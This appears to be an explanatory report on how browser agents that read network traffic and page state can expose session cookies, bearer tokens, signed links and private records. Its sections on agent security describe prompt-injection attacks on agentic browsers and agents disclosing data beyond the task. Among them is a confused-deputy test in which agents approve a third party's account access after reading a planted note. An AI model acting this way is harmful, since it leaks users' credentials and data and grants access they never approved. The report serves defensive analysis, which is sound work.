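# Browser agents that read network traffic and page content: exposure of session tokens, cookies and private data

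## How a signed-in browser proves who the user is, and how an agent connects to it

A browser agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a web browser, such as opening a page, clicking a button or filling in a form, and then reads the results. People use these agents to book travel, return purchases, apply for jobs and debug websites. Much of that work requires a login, so users often connect the agent to a browser that is already signed in to their accounts. Depending on the connection, the agent can then read the pages on the screen, hidden data in those pages, and the messages between the browser and each site. Some of those messages contain the strings that prove a user has logged in. Anyone who obtains such a string can often use the account without the password.

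### One login, step by step

HTTP is the protocol that carries web pages. The browser sends a request and the site's server sends back a response, but nothing in the protocol links one exchange to the next. Each message has a header, which holds fields describing the message, such as its content type. It usually also has a body, which holds the content itself, such as the text of a page or the entries in a form.

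A site therefore needs some way to connect a series of requests to one user. *Using HTTP cookies*, part of MDN's reference for web developers, describes the usual method. The user types a name and password, and the browser sends them to the server. If they are correct, the server returns a session token, a string that identifies this login. The token travels in a cookie, a small value that the browser stores and sends with every later request to the same site. When the user opens another page, the server checks the token and returns the user's own version of the page, so the browser doesn't have to send the password again.

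Bingler, West and Wilander (2026), in *Cookies*, the current text of the cookie standard, give an example of the header field in which a server hands over such a token:

`Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42; Path=/; Secure; HttpOnly`

From then on, the browser sends the same string in the `Cookie` field of its requests to that server. The server uses the string only as a key to look up its own record of the session, so a leaked string reveals less than a leaked cookie that contains personal details. However, the server still accepts the string from anyone who sends it. Bingler and colleagues point out that encrypting the cookie's contents does not prevent this, because an attacker can move the encrypted cookie to another browser or send it again later.

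How long the string keeps working depends on the site. The standard suggests that two weeks is reasonable for a typical session identifier and recommends that browsers keep no cookie beyond 400 days. A cookie with no expiry date should be deleted when the browsing session ends, but MDN warns that browsers that restore the previous session on restart can keep it indefinitely. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, which signs off on internet standards, approved the revised cookie text in December 2025 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025).

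### What the cookie attributes do, and where HttpOnly stops

The words at the end of the example are attributes, conditions that the server sets and the browser enforces. `Secure` restricts the cookie to encrypted connections. Without it, an attacker who controls the network can redirect the browser to an unencrypted address at the same site and read the cookie when the browser sends it.

Another attribute, `SameSite`, controls whether the browser attaches the cookie to requests that begin on a different site. With `Strict`, the browser does not attach it. With `Lax`, the default, the browser attaches it only when navigating to the site, for instance when the user follows a link. With `None`, the browser attaches it whether or not it is navigating to the site.

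`HttpOnly` stops page scripts from reading the cookie. Most pages run scripts, which are small JavaScript programs that can normally ask the browser for the page's cookies. In a cross-site scripting attack, a script planted in a bank's page could read the session cookie and send it to the attacker. When the cookie is `HttpOnly`, the browser withholds it from scripts but still sends it to the server.

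MDN's statement that an `HttpOnly` cookie "can only be accessed when it reaches the server" is true for scripts in pages but not for debugging tools. Bingler and colleagues define the attribute as an instruction to omit the cookie from "non-HTTP APIs", such as a browser function that exposes cookies to scripts, and a debugger does not depend on those functions. Chrome's debugging and automation tools use the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), an interface for inspecting and controlling the browser from outside the page. Its documentation, Chrome DevTools' *Network Domain*, lists a command that returns the name and value of each of a page's cookies, with a flag showing whether the cookie is `HttpOnly`. The results therefore include values that scripts cannot read. The protocol can also report the raw request headers as they leave the browser. `HttpOnly` does not prevent any of this data from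 reaching an agent; whether it does depends on what the tool between the protocol and the agent passes on.

### Tokens that live outside cookies

Many web applications use a bearer token instead of a session cookie, or alongside one. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines it as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same way as any other holder, with no further proof of identity. Requests normally carry it in the `Authorization` header, after the word "Bearer".

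The browser attaches cookies to requests automatically, but a script in the page usually has to add a bearer token to each request, so the script must be able to read the token. The token also has to reach the page, commonly in a response body. The sample response that Jones and Hardt print has a body containing an access token that expires after 3,600 seconds and a refresh token, which the application can exchange for a new access token. A tool that hides headers but shows bodies would expose both tokens. The specification also allows a token in the web address, but advises against it because software along the way is likely to log the address.

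Between requests, the script commonly keeps the token in local storage, which survives when the user closes the browser, or in session storage, which normally lasts as long as the tab. MDN notes that the browser never sends data from these stores to the server automatically. The stores also have no equivalent of `HttpOnly`, so any script running as part of the site can read them.

Anti-forgery tokens exist because a browser may attach a site's cookies to a request that another site triggered. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* gives the example of a user who has logged in to a bank and then visits a malicious page. The page contains a form addressed to the bank, with the attacker as recipient and 1,000 as the amount, and a script that submits the form as soon as the page loads. If the browser attaches the bank's cookie, the bank receives what looks like a valid order from its customer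 and transfers the money, even though the attacker never sees the cookie. Bingler and colleagues call cookies a form of "ambient authority" because the browser may supply the user's authorization for an address that somebody else chose.

To block such requests, the site embeds an unpredictable value, called an anti-forgery token, in each page it serves, usually in a hidden form field. It acts on a request only if the request includes the right token. Scripts that send requests copy the token into an extra header field. `SameSite` also helps, but MDN recommends it only as a supplement, partly because it treats all subdomains of a site as one. An agent that reads page state (the elements, form values, script variables and stored data of a loaded page) can read the token, which does not log anyone in and is of little use without the session it belongs to.

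### Origins and the same-origin policy

The malicious page could defeat the anti-forgery check if it could read the token on the bank's page. Browsers prevent this with the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of scheme (`http` or `https`), host and port, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions of one address count as different origins. According to web.dev's *same origin policy*, a page may generally embed material from another origin, but its scripts may not read it. For instance, a news site can display another company's page in a frame, but the news site's scripts cannot read that page's contents.

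W3C's *Same Origin Policy* describes the policy's aim as letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions at honest ones. The policy restricts scripts in pages but not the user, who can read text in one tab and type it into another. An agent has much the same freedom if it operates the browser as a user would.

### The agent's loop

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of observing, planning and acting that web agents share. Software around the model captures the browser's current state as HTML, a screenshot, the accessibility tree (a structured outline of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers), or a mixture of these. The model uses this observation and the user's task to choose an action, which an automation program such as Playwright carries out. The software then captures the new state and the cycle repeats.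 It ends when the agent completes the task, can make no further progress, or decides to stop (*Atomicity for Agents*, 2026).

The model's context is the text and images it receives at a step. Because a model retains nothing between calls, the software resends earlier observations. Cheong and colleagues note that the context therefore accumulates material as the agent moves from page to page, including material unrelated to the task. Browsers with a built-in agent keep a similar record. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes an interaction history that records the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses at each step.

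The loop also carries information between sites, because an agent can read a page on one origin and act on another in the next step. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes the agent as a channel between origins that the browser otherwise separates.

### Three ways to connect an agent

An agent can connect through a browser extension, an add-on the user installs in an ordinary browser. The extension works in the browsing session that is already open, so it starts with whatever logins the user has there. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is one example. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested it and six other products in January and February 2026. They advised particular caution because an extension has strong powers, such as inserting its own JavaScript into pages.

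Programmers can connect a coding agent to a browser through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Google's Chrome DevTools for agents includes such a server, which inspects and controls Chrome through the DevTools Protocol. By default, the server opens a new Chrome window with its own browser profile, the set of cookies, stored data, history and settings that one browser identity uses. The profile starts with none of the user's existing logins but can acquire logins later. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) observes that real agent systems add a persistent profile so that logins last from one session to the next.

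In December 2025, Chrome (2025) announced that the server could also connect to the browser the user is already running, which lets an agent investigate a fault on a page that requires sign-in without signing in again. The user must turn on remote debugging and approve each connection in a dialog, and Chrome shows a banner while the agent is connected. Chrome's setup guide warns that an agent connected to an authenticated session "can effectively act on your behalf".

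Other companies have built the agent into the browser. In Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, the user browses as usual and gives instructions in a side panel, and the agent works on the same pages. How much the agent can read varies widely between products. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in their tests that the most restrictive browsers gave the model limited information about a page in a fixed format, while most of the least restrictive ones let the agent use the browser much as a person would. They classed Brave, Edge and Firefox as more cautious, and Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini as more powerful and riskier.

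### Exposure, disclosure and theft

Exposure means private data or a secret enters the agent's context or the records kept of its work. Suppose a developer notices a failing request on a page behind a login, selects it in Chrome's network panel and asks a coding agent to find the fault, as Chrome suggests doing. If the tool passes on the request's full headers, the session cookie enters the agent's context. No attacker is involved, but a working copy of the cookie now exists outside the browser, and the developer may not know it.

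Disclosure means that the agent passes private data to a party that should not have it, whether or not anyone attacked. Cheong and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to return a purchase and supplies only the item, the date and the reason. The shop's form has a field for additional information. A person might leave it blank, but the agent can search the order history and payment details in the logged-in account and submit what it finds. Across three agent frameworks and six models, forms designed to exploit this behavior produced unauthorized disclosure at an average rate of about 37%, without any prompt injection. A simulated adversary chose the fields and wrote the guidance beside them, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents overshare on ordinary sites.

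Theft means that an attacker deliberately obtains the data or the use of the login. Attackers usually do this to agents through prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. This works because the user's request and the text of a web page both enter the model's context, and the model cannot reliably tell which to obey.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a theft of this kind on ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker's page displays a page from another origin in a frame, and the user asks the agent for a summary. Planted text leads the agent to include the framed content in the summary and enter it in a form, which then submits itself to the attacker. A script on the attacker's page could not have read that frame. The attack works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to frame it and its cookie settings let the login work inside the frame.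 OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the agent could reach across origins than of how reliably a hostile page could take control of it.

An attacker can also exploit a login without stealing any tokens. Security researchers have long called this pattern the "confused deputy", after a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A caller who had no right to change that file named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hossen argues that a browser agent is in the compiler's position because it uses the authority of the user's session to act on a target supplied by a web page.

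To test this, Hossen asked agents to summarize a page of work notes. A two-sentence note on the page described an access request as an obstacle that somebody had to clear, and linked to it. The agent followed the link to a consent screen on another origin and approved a third party's access to the user's account. In another scenario, the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, with no defense in place, completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs. In 92 runs with a harmless note instead, no agent sent the request. The test server required neither a login nor a second confirmation, so a service that asks for the password again before granting access might well resist the attack better.

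The attack in those runs did not need to read any cookie or token, so hiding them all from the agent would not have stopped it. An anti-forgery token would not have stopped it either, because the agent loads the service's genuine form and submits it with the correct token. On a real service, the third party would have gained its own access, which would have outlasted the agent's session.

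## What network inspection reveals: addresses, headers and bodies

Network inspection gives an agent copies of the messages that the browser exchanges with sites. HTTPS encrypts messages only while they travel between browser and server. A debugging tool works inside the browser, so it can read each request before encryption and each response after decryption. When a user submits a login form, for example, the request usually contains the password as plain text, and a tool that reads request bodies can pass it to the agent.

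### Three levels of reading

How much the agent learns depends on which parts of each message its tool returns. At the address level, the tool returns only each request's method, status and full web address, including any values after a question mark. The method is a word such as GET, which fetches something, or POST, which submits something. The status is the number the server uses to report the outcome, such as 200 for success or 401 for a request without a valid login. At the header level, the tool also returns the request and response headers. At the body level, it returns the content of both messages as well.

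Chrome's debugging interface, the DevTools Protocol, separates the material in much the same way. According to its documentation, the browser reports each request in one event and its raw headers in another, and returns a response body only when a tool requests it with a separate command. The division isn't exact, because a short request body can arrive with the first event.

This separation may be for efficiency rather than privacy. Chrome offers extensions a related interface for reading traffic, and its log of requests similarly leaves out their content. *chrome.devtools.network*, a page on Google's Chrome for Developers site, gives efficiency as the reason and explains that an extension can fetch the content with one more call.

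### A payroll page at each level

Suppose an employee has logged in to a payroll site. The page in front of her shows only her name and the next payday. To fill it in, a script sends a GET request to this address:

`payroll.example/api/employee/4182`

"Api" stands for application programming interface, the part of a site that exchanges data with programs instead of showing pages to people. The browser attaches the session cookie to the request, and the script adds a bearer token. The server returns the employee's record as a list of named fields. Besides her name and payday, the record contains her bank account number, home address and a renewed access token, which the script will use when the current one expires.

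The page also fetches her latest payslip, which the payroll company keeps with a storage provider:

`storage.example/payslips/4182-nov.pdf?expires=1800&signature=9f2c71ab`

This is a signed link. The storage provider asks for no login, and anyone who has the address can download the file until 18:00.

| Level of reading | What the employee request reveals | What the payslip request reveals |
|---|---|---|
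| Address, method and status | She has an account at this payroll site, her record number is 4182, and the request succeeded | The whole signed link, and therefore access to the payslip until the link expires |
| Headers as well | The session cookie and the bearer token | The type and size of the file |
| Bodies as well | Her name, payday, bank account number and home address, and the renewed access token | The payslip itself, with her pay and tax |

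Each level returns more than the one before, but the most sensitive item isn't always at the deepest level. A tool that hides every header and body still exposes the payslip, because the link to it is in the address. If the tool hides only the bodies, the agent still receives the cookie and the current bearer token, and if it hides only the headers, the agent still receives the renewed token from the body. How useful a copied token is also depends on the site. If the payroll server requires both the cookie and the bearer token, the renewed token is useless without the cookie.

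### How an address can leak by itself

The part of an address after the question mark is the query string, a list of named values. Sites put values there, including secrets, because they stay in the link when it is emailed or when another site redirects the browser to it.

In the payroll example, the server creates the link by signing the file's path and an expiry time with a secret key. When a request arrives, the storage provider recomputes the signature and returns the file if the two signatures match and the link has not expired. It checks nothing else, so the link also works in another browser or for another person. If someone changes 4182 in the path to a colleague's number, however, the signature no longer matches and the provider refuses the request.

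A password-reset link emailed to a user contains a long random value, and anyone who opens the link can choose a new password. If an agent opens it during a task, the value appears in the agent's list of requests. Completing the reset normally makes the value useless. If the agent or the user abandons the reset halfway, the value usually keeps working until it expires, and a copy may be enough to take over the account.

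Sign-in codes appear when a user logs in to one site through an account at another company, such as Google. Once the user agrees, that company redirects the browser back to the site with a one-time code in the address, and the site's server exchanges the code for tokens. These codes are usually of limited use to a thief because the server normally redeems them as soon as the browser arrives, so they have already been used by the time an agent lists the requests. Many sites also tie the code to a second secret that isn't in the address. However, a sign-in that fails halfway can leave an unused code behind, and a developer might ask an agent to investigate that kind of failure.

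The record number 4182 identifies an employee but isn't a credential. On a well-built site, a stranger can't use it to retrieve her record, because the server first checks that the login belongs to her. Some sites check only that the requester has logged in, so any employee who changes the number in the address receives a colleague's record. Even where the server checks properly, a number that appears in several systems lets a reader link the records in those systems to the same person.

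Addresses can contain private facts as well as identifiers. When a search form uses GET, the browser puts the user's entries into the query string. A list of addresses from a health site may therefore include the name of the condition the user looked up.

Claude in Chrome, the current name of Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension, has a tool that seems to work at the address level. The security company Zenity extracted the extension's list of tools from its system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a model. As Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes it, one tool lists every request from a given tab without headers or message bodies. Zenity nevertheless warns that the tool can give the model OAuth tokens, session identifiers and private IDs. (OAuth is the standard behind most "log in with" buttons, and behind permissions that let one application use an account at another.)

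If the description of the tool is right, those values can reach the model only through addresses. Zenity's analysis is good evidence that the tool can expose such values, but it includes no captured traffic and so doesn't show how often this happens. On sites that follow the bearer-token specification and keep tokens out of addresses, an agent is probably more likely to find already-used codes, record numbers and signed links than a long-lived token. Older and carelessly built sites may expose more. Zenity examined the extension around December 18, when its beta reached all paying subscribers, and Anthropic may have changed the tool since.

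### What the headers add

Headers matter mainly because they can let someone else act as the user. Someone who reads the bank account number in the payroll record learns one private fact, but someone who has the session cookie may be able to open every page the employee can open and change the account her pay goes into.

Response headers also contain secrets. A server that starts or renews a session sends the new cookie in the `Set-Cookie` field. When it redirects the browser, it puts the destination address in the `Location` field, including any sign-in code or signature in that address. Many requests include a `Referer` field with the address of the page that caused them. Browsers normally shorten this address to its origin when the request goes to a different origin. Within the same origin, they also send the path and query string, so a secret in one page's address can reappear in the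 headers of later requests.

Chrome can report more cookies than the site receives. Chrome DevTools documents a list of cookies "potentially associated" with each request, including those the browser held back and why. Chrome also reports cookies that a server tried to set but the browser refused to store. These lists may help a developer find out why a user appears logged out. But if a tool forwards the full lists, the agent may also receive working cookies that the browser never sent with the request.

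An agent can obtain the session cookie even if it connects after the login. The protocol reports network activity only after a tool turns tracking on, so a tool that attaches late misses the request that contained the password. But the next request to the site includes the session cookie, and the agent can trigger one by reloading the page.

### Why a body often holds more than the page

The payroll server returns the whole record because several screens use it. The summary page needs the name and the payday, the page for changing bank details needs the account number, and the company's phone app may need other fields. Programmers often find it easier to return everything and display only the relevant fields on each screen than to write a separate response for each one. Other fields, such as the renewed token, are only for the script and never appear on screen.

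The payroll company has not necessarily done anything wrong, since the record is the employee's own and she could read all of it herself in Chrome's developer tools. The risk changes when she lets an agent read "the payroll page" for her, because she will probably judge the risk by the two facts on the screen, while the agent may also receive her address and bank details. Responses can also contain other people's data. For example, a staff directory might show names and job titles while its response includes private phone numbers.

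When a list is long, the page may contain only part of the data behind it. Mandalivia's *Scrape Your Browser Into Your Second Brain*, a post on a personal blog, describes a move between hosting companies, from Dreamhost to Cloudflare. To record 81 email forwarding rules, the writer connected Claude to a browser already signed in to Dreamhost's control panel. The agent found only 12 of the rules when it read the rows from the page's elements, because the panel used virtual rendering, which creates elements only for the rows on the screen and replaces them as the user scrolls.

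The agent then looked through the network requests and found the one that loaded the rules. The response contained every field of each rule as structured data, but the request fetched only 20 records at a time. The agent ran a script (an ability covered in the next section) in the page to resend the request with a larger page size, and received the complete list. The writer says the job took two minutes.

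The case shows that a page's elements can contain only a small part of the data behind it. However, it is one person's account of one control panel, and the user could have seen the missing rows by scrolling. The case does not show how often sites send fields they never display.

The writer states that "no credentials are exchanged" in this arrangement, because the user never gives the agent a password. But the post later warns that the agent can see cookies, headers and authentication tokens, and that warning is the better guide to security.

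Chat services and live dashboards often keep a single connection open and send messages over it in both directions, instead of making a separate request for each one. Chrome DevTools also lists events that report each message with its content. A tool that forwards these events can therefore show an agent a conversation as it happens, even if the tool doesn't return ordinary response bodies.

### What current tools return

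Playwright's own MCP server provides addresses, headers and bodies in separate steps. According to Playwright's *Network & Mocking*, one tool returns a numbered list of the requests since the page loaded, with the method, address and status of each. By default, it omits images, fonts and scripts that loaded successfully. The agent can pass a number from the list to a second tool, which returns that request's headers and instructions for getting the request or response body in a further call.

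On the payroll page, the list would already show the signed payslip link. If the output is as full as Playwright describes, one call to the second tool would add the bearer token and the cookie, and another would add the bank account number. Because the payslip is a PDF rather than plain text, the server would save it to disk and give the agent the file's location.

An agent needs no extra permission from the server to move from one level to the next. Playwright's overview of the server lists both tools in the core set, which is always enabled. The server also keeps cookies and login state between sessions by default, so an agent inspecting traffic may find a login that the user made for a task last week.

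Chrome DevTools for agents, Google's MCP server, also has a tool that lists requests and another that returns one in detail. *Chrome DevTools MCP*, an entry in the independent directory Claude Marketplaces, records the tools' parameters as they appeared on a running server in June 2026. The detail tool returns the request and response bodies directly to the agent unless the agent names a file to save them in. A single call could therefore bring the entire payroll record into the agent's context. With Playwright, the agent has to ask for the body separately.

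Google's list tool normally covers requests since the last navigation, but the agent can also request those preserved from the last three. A login through another company takes the browser through several addresses in quick succession, so this option can bring back earlier addresses that may contain sign-in codes. Chrome for Developers' *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 152)* (2026) announced a limit on how many requests the server retains per navigation. The limit, which Google lists among improvements to stability, does not restrict what each request contains.

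Chrome for Developers' list of the server's settings shows that the network tools are on by default and that an option to redact sensitive headers is off by default. Chrome DevTools warns in the server's introductory file that the server exposes the browser's content to connected programs, and advises users not to share sensitive or personal information that they want to keep from those programs. Users cannot easily follow this advice when the sensitive part of a response never appears on the screen.

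Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, has a built-in browser that the assistant can control. According to Cursor's *Browser*, the assistant can track calls to a site's API, analyze the data sent in requests and check response statuses. This covers addresses and at least some request bodies, but Cursor does not specify whether the assistant also receives headers or response bodies. The browser writes its logs to files, and the assistant searches them and reads only the lines it needs. Cursor says this keeps the model's context small. It could also keep some secrets out of the context, although they would still be in the files.

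Cursor asks the user to approve each browser action by default. Approval is a weak check on network reading in particular, because the user must decide before knowing what the response contains. The documented tools also may not always work. A user's bug report on Cursor's forum, *The agent cannot access the network and the browser console*, describes the network and console tools in version 2.5.20 returning output in a format the assistant could not process.

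OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine or server, appears to read only the addresses of network requests. Its *Browser agent tools* describes an action that reads the collected network log, filters it by address or resource type, and returns the 50 most recent entries by default. The description does not mention headers or bodies.

Users may find it hard to discover which level a product reaches. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* confirms in a short passage on console logs that Claude can read network requests, but does not list the fields that Claude receives. The guide's table of required permissions says that the `debugger` permission is used for clicking, typing and taking screenshots, but does not mention network traffic.

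### Why developers want this access

Developers use network inspection mainly to find faults, and each level helps find different ones. If the payday on the payroll page is blank, the list of addresses may be enough to explain why. A status of 401 suggests that the login has expired, 500 means that the server failed, and a missing request means that the script never ran. If the status is 200, the address level offers little more help, but the headers might show that the browser did not send a cookie the server needed.

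Sometimes only the response body shows why a page is failing. For example, the server's programmers may have renamed a field from `payday` to `next_pay_date`, while the page's script still looks for the old name. The address, status and headers would look normal. An agent that couldn't read the body would have to guess, or ask the developer to paste the response into the conversation. Pasting exposes the same record, although the developer can remove any bank details first.

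Product documentation shows that this use is ordinary. Snowflake's *Agentic Browser* suggests asking the agent which requests a page sends when the user clicks a button, and the agent reports the calls, the data sent and the responses. Google's server comes with written instructions for agents on debugging cookies, sessions and authentication. Developers especially want this help on signed-in pages, because company dashboards often require single sign-on or access to a private network. Google explains in Chrome for Developers' *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* that asking an agent to sign in often fails, so the developer signs in and the agent takes over the session.

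Much of this work doesn't require the secret values. To find out why a login fails, an agent usually needs to know whether a cookie was present, which attributes it had, when it expires and why the browser rejected it. The string inside the cookie rarely helps, except when the page keeps sending an old value after the server has issued a new one. Masking the values of cookies and tokens should therefore hinder debugging fairly little, while removing response bodies would hinder it much more, because it would hide faults in the data.

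Removing bodies would also prevent agents from using them to find the interface behind a site. The Mandalivia writer needed Dreamhost's data in a structured form and found it in the response that the control panel relied on. The directory Glama lists a server that records a task as the user performs it in Chrome, including complete headers and bodies, and then generates a program that repeats the task. The server's developers present full access to traffic as its advantage over tools that use only screenshots.

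When one response supplies an authentication token that the next request needs, the generated program stores the token in a variable and passes it on. The program needs the real token when it runs, but the model could in principle write the program knowing only the name of the field that will contain the token.

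## What page inspection and script execution reveal

An agent that can't read network traffic can still find much of the same data in the page itself. By the time a page appears, the browser has turned the site's responses into page elements, and scripts have often stored some of the data for later use. Tools differ in how much of this data they can read beyond what the user sees.

Suppose a patient has signed in to a clinic's site. The screen shows her next appointment and a form where she has just typed a new phone number. Her past appointments are further down the page. The page also contains a doctor's note in a closed panel and a hidden form field with an anti-forgery token. The site's script keeps a bearer token in local storage, and the session cookie is `HttpOnly`.

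| Way of reading | What it returns from the clinic's page | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The next appointment and the typed phone number | Anything below the visible area |
| Visible text | The next appointment and the past ones | The typed number, the note and the hidden field |
| The browser's accessibility tree | The same text, the typed number and the address behind each link | The note and the hidden field |
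| Page source | The same text, the note and the anti-forgery token | The typed number and the stored bearer token |
| Console messages | Whatever the site's scripts have printed | Everything they have not printed |
| Memory snapshot | Data the scripts are holding, including the bearer token if one of them has loaded it | The session cookie |
| Script run in the page | All the text and form values, hidden or not, and the stored bearer token | The session cookie |

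### Why each method returns something different

A screenshot contains only what the user could see at that moment. Text extraction can also capture hidden text, such as a doctor's note, depending on how the programmer wrote the tool. Browsers offer one function that leaves out hidden text and another that includes it.

According to Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree*, the accessibility tree that browsers build for screen readers includes roles, names, values and states. For example, if a patient fills in a phone field, the role is "textbox", the name is the field's label and the value is the number the patient typed. Browsers normally omit hidden elements because screen reader users don't need them.

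Page source is the HTML behind the page. Google's Chrome DevTools for agents controls Chrome through Puppeteer, a programming library whose *Page class* lists a function that returns a page's full HTML. The HTML includes hidden fields and programmers' comments, but not text the user has typed, which the browser keeps separately. Many sites also embed a block of data in the HTML so that their scripts can start without another request. If the payroll site worked this way, a tool that hid every response body would still expose the employee's whole record through the page source.

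Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested what seven products could read on a web page. Their test page stated which animals a fictional Alice likes, with one animal in a hidden element and another visible only after scrolling. All seven products found the animal further down, but only ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome found the hidden one. Atlas, Claude, Comet and Chrome with Gemini could also report text typed into an ordinary text box. Claude could read a masked password too, as could Atlas in its agent mode. The negative results are less certain than the positive ones, because a product that failed at least four times may have been unable to read the hidden element, or its model may not have tried.

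### Claude in Chrome in detail

Claude in Chrome has had most of these abilities since December 18, 2025. On that date, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), it gained access to console output and, through Claude Code, to network requests and the state of page elements. The most detailed public description is *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (2026), published on March 1 by the pseudonymous programmer sshh12, who read the extension's source code and listed its 21 tools.

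The `read_page` tool returns what the extension calls an accessibility tree. The extension builds this tree itself instead of using the one Chrome provides for screen readers. It inserts a script that goes through the page's elements, down to 15 levels by default, and writes a line for each one. The line gives the element's role and name, a reference number the agent can use to click on it, and details such as a link's address. For a drop-down menu, the script lists every option, including those hidden until the user opens the menu.

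According to its description, the tool returns all elements by default, "including non-visible ones". The agent would therefore probably receive the doctor's note on the clinic's page, although Chrome's own tree would omit it.

It is less clear whether the tree includes the contents of form fields. The sample output that sshh12 prints shows a text field's type and placeholder but no value, so the tree might list the hidden field without its token. However, in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests a few weeks earlier, Claude reported typed text and said it had used the page-reading tool. They caution that agents' accounts of their own behavior are not necessarily reliable, so Claude may have used another tool.

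The output has a default limit of 50,000 characters, or about 8,000 words of English. If a page exceeds it, the tool returns an error that suggests reading fewer levels or only one part of the page. The limit keeps a single result from filling the model's context, but it does little to protect private data because the agent can change the limit or read the page part by part.

Two other reading tools can also expose more than a user might expect:

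- `get_page_text` looks for the main part of the page, such as an article, and returns its text with the page's title and full address. If the address contains a password-reset value, the agent receives that too.
- `find` locates elements from a description such as "login button". It builds the full tree, sends it to a second model and gives the agent at most 20 matches. The agent sees a short list, but the second model has received the whole page.

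These details describe version 1.0.105, which ExtensionAuditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report* records as of November 4, 2026, so Anthropic has had eight months to change them. The closest current description is Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers who want Claude to operate a browser inside their own applications. The tool's `read_page` has the same depth and character limits, but by default it returns only visible elements. The "all" setting adds those outside the visible area. The console, network and script tools are off until the developer enables them.

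This tool is separate from the extension, and each developer writes the code that produces the tree, so the guide doesn't show that the extension has changed in the same way. Anthropic's current user guide for the extension does not specify whether Claude receives hidden elements by default. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can check for themselves in a menu that shows the full list of browser tools, as Anthropic explains in its guide to using Claude Code with Chrome.

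The advice to ordinary users doesn't cover everything these abilities can reach. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that Claude takes screenshots and that anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation, and it advises users to "be mindful of what's visible". A patient who followed that advice by closing the panel with the doctor's note before starting Claude might still expose the note. Anthropic also recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts, which protects her better because it doesn't depend on her knowing what the page contains.

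### Console messages

The console is a log that programmers use while building a site. It shows messages from the site's scripts and errors from the browser. Few users open it, and programmers sometimes leave in lines they wrote for testing. If the clinic's programmer left in a line that printed the server's whole reply to a login, every patient's console would contain a bearer token. Zenity Labs points out that programmers have assumed that only they would read the console, which is no longer true when an agent can read it.

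Secrets can also reach the console without such a mistake. When a request fails, Chrome normally prints an error that includes the address. If the address was a signed link, the signature is then in the log, where an agent could find it even if the user had turned off its network tools. Anthropic tells developers that console and network entries often contain secrets, such as tokens in addresses, and advises them to remove values that look like credentials before the model receives them.

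In version 1.0.56, the extension's console tool returned up to 100 messages by default, only from the site currently open, and could filter them by a search pattern. In its Claude Code guide, Anthropic recommends asking for specific patterns because logs can be long. This also keeps unrelated messages out of the context. For example, a search for "error" would skip the printed login reply unless the reply contained that word.

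### Memory snapshots

A memory snapshot, or heap snapshot, is a record of the objects and text that a page's scripts hold in memory at one moment. Programmers use snapshots to find out why a page uses more and more memory. Google's Chrome DevTools server has five tools for working with snapshots, including ones that take a snapshot, summarize it and find what keeps a given object in memory. The server also has a setting for experimental memory tools.

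A snapshot can contain data that the page has fetched but not displayed. On the clinic's site, that could include the complete patient record, or a message that the script has decrypted but not yet shown. It can also contain a token that a script keeps only in a variable. Some programmers store tokens this way instead of in local storage because other scripts cannot easily find them there. The `HttpOnly` session cookie should not appear, because the browser does not give it to the page's scripts.

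Memory snapshots are large, and an agent looking for a memory leak mostly needs the number and size of objects. Memory tools therefore probably expose sensitive data less often than console or page-reading tools, though few other tools give such deep access to a page.

### What a script in the page can and cannot obtain

A script tool lets the agent write JavaScript and run it in the open page. The browser treats this code as part of the page, so the same-origin policy gives it the same access as the site's own scripts. It can read every element and form value, the page's global variables, local and session storage, and any cookie without the `HttpOnly` attribute.

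A script that the agent runs in a page can make requests that carry an `HttpOnly` cookie, even though it cannot read the cookie. Suppose a patient is logged in to a clinic's website, and the agent's script requests the patient's full record from the clinic's server. The browser attaches the session cookie, just as it does when the page makes a request. The server returns the record, and the script passes it to the agent. `SameSite` doesn't block the request, because it comes from the clinic's own page. If the server also requires an anti-forgery token, the script can copy it from a hidden field on the page.

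`HttpOnly` makes it harder to copy the session cookie and use it elsewhere, but does not stop a script from using the login while the page is open. Some sites weaken the protection against copying by offering an address where the page's script can exchange a long-lived login, stored in an `HttpOnly` cookie, for a fresh bearer token. An agent's script can request the same exchange and receive a token that works outside the browser.

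With these rights, a script tool can recover much of what a network tool would have shown:

- **Addresses:** Browsers keep a timing record of the files and data a page has loaded. Scripts can read this record, including the full addresses.
- **Response bodies:** A script can send a request again and read the new response, as the Mandalivia writer's agent did to get all 81 forwarding rules. This fails for responses that the server gives only once, and repeating a request that submits something may submit it twice.
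- **Headers:** A script can read most headers of a response from its own site, but not `Set-Cookie`. It cannot see the `Cookie` field that the browser adds to requests. It can usually obtain the bearer token, since the page's own script uses it.

The main limit is the same-origin policy, but it restricts a single script more than it restricts the agent, which can open another company's site and run a second script there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found that Claude for Chrome would run a script inside a frame from another origin, which the outer page's own scripts could not do. Their test only changed the frame's background color, but a script with that access can also read the frame's text.

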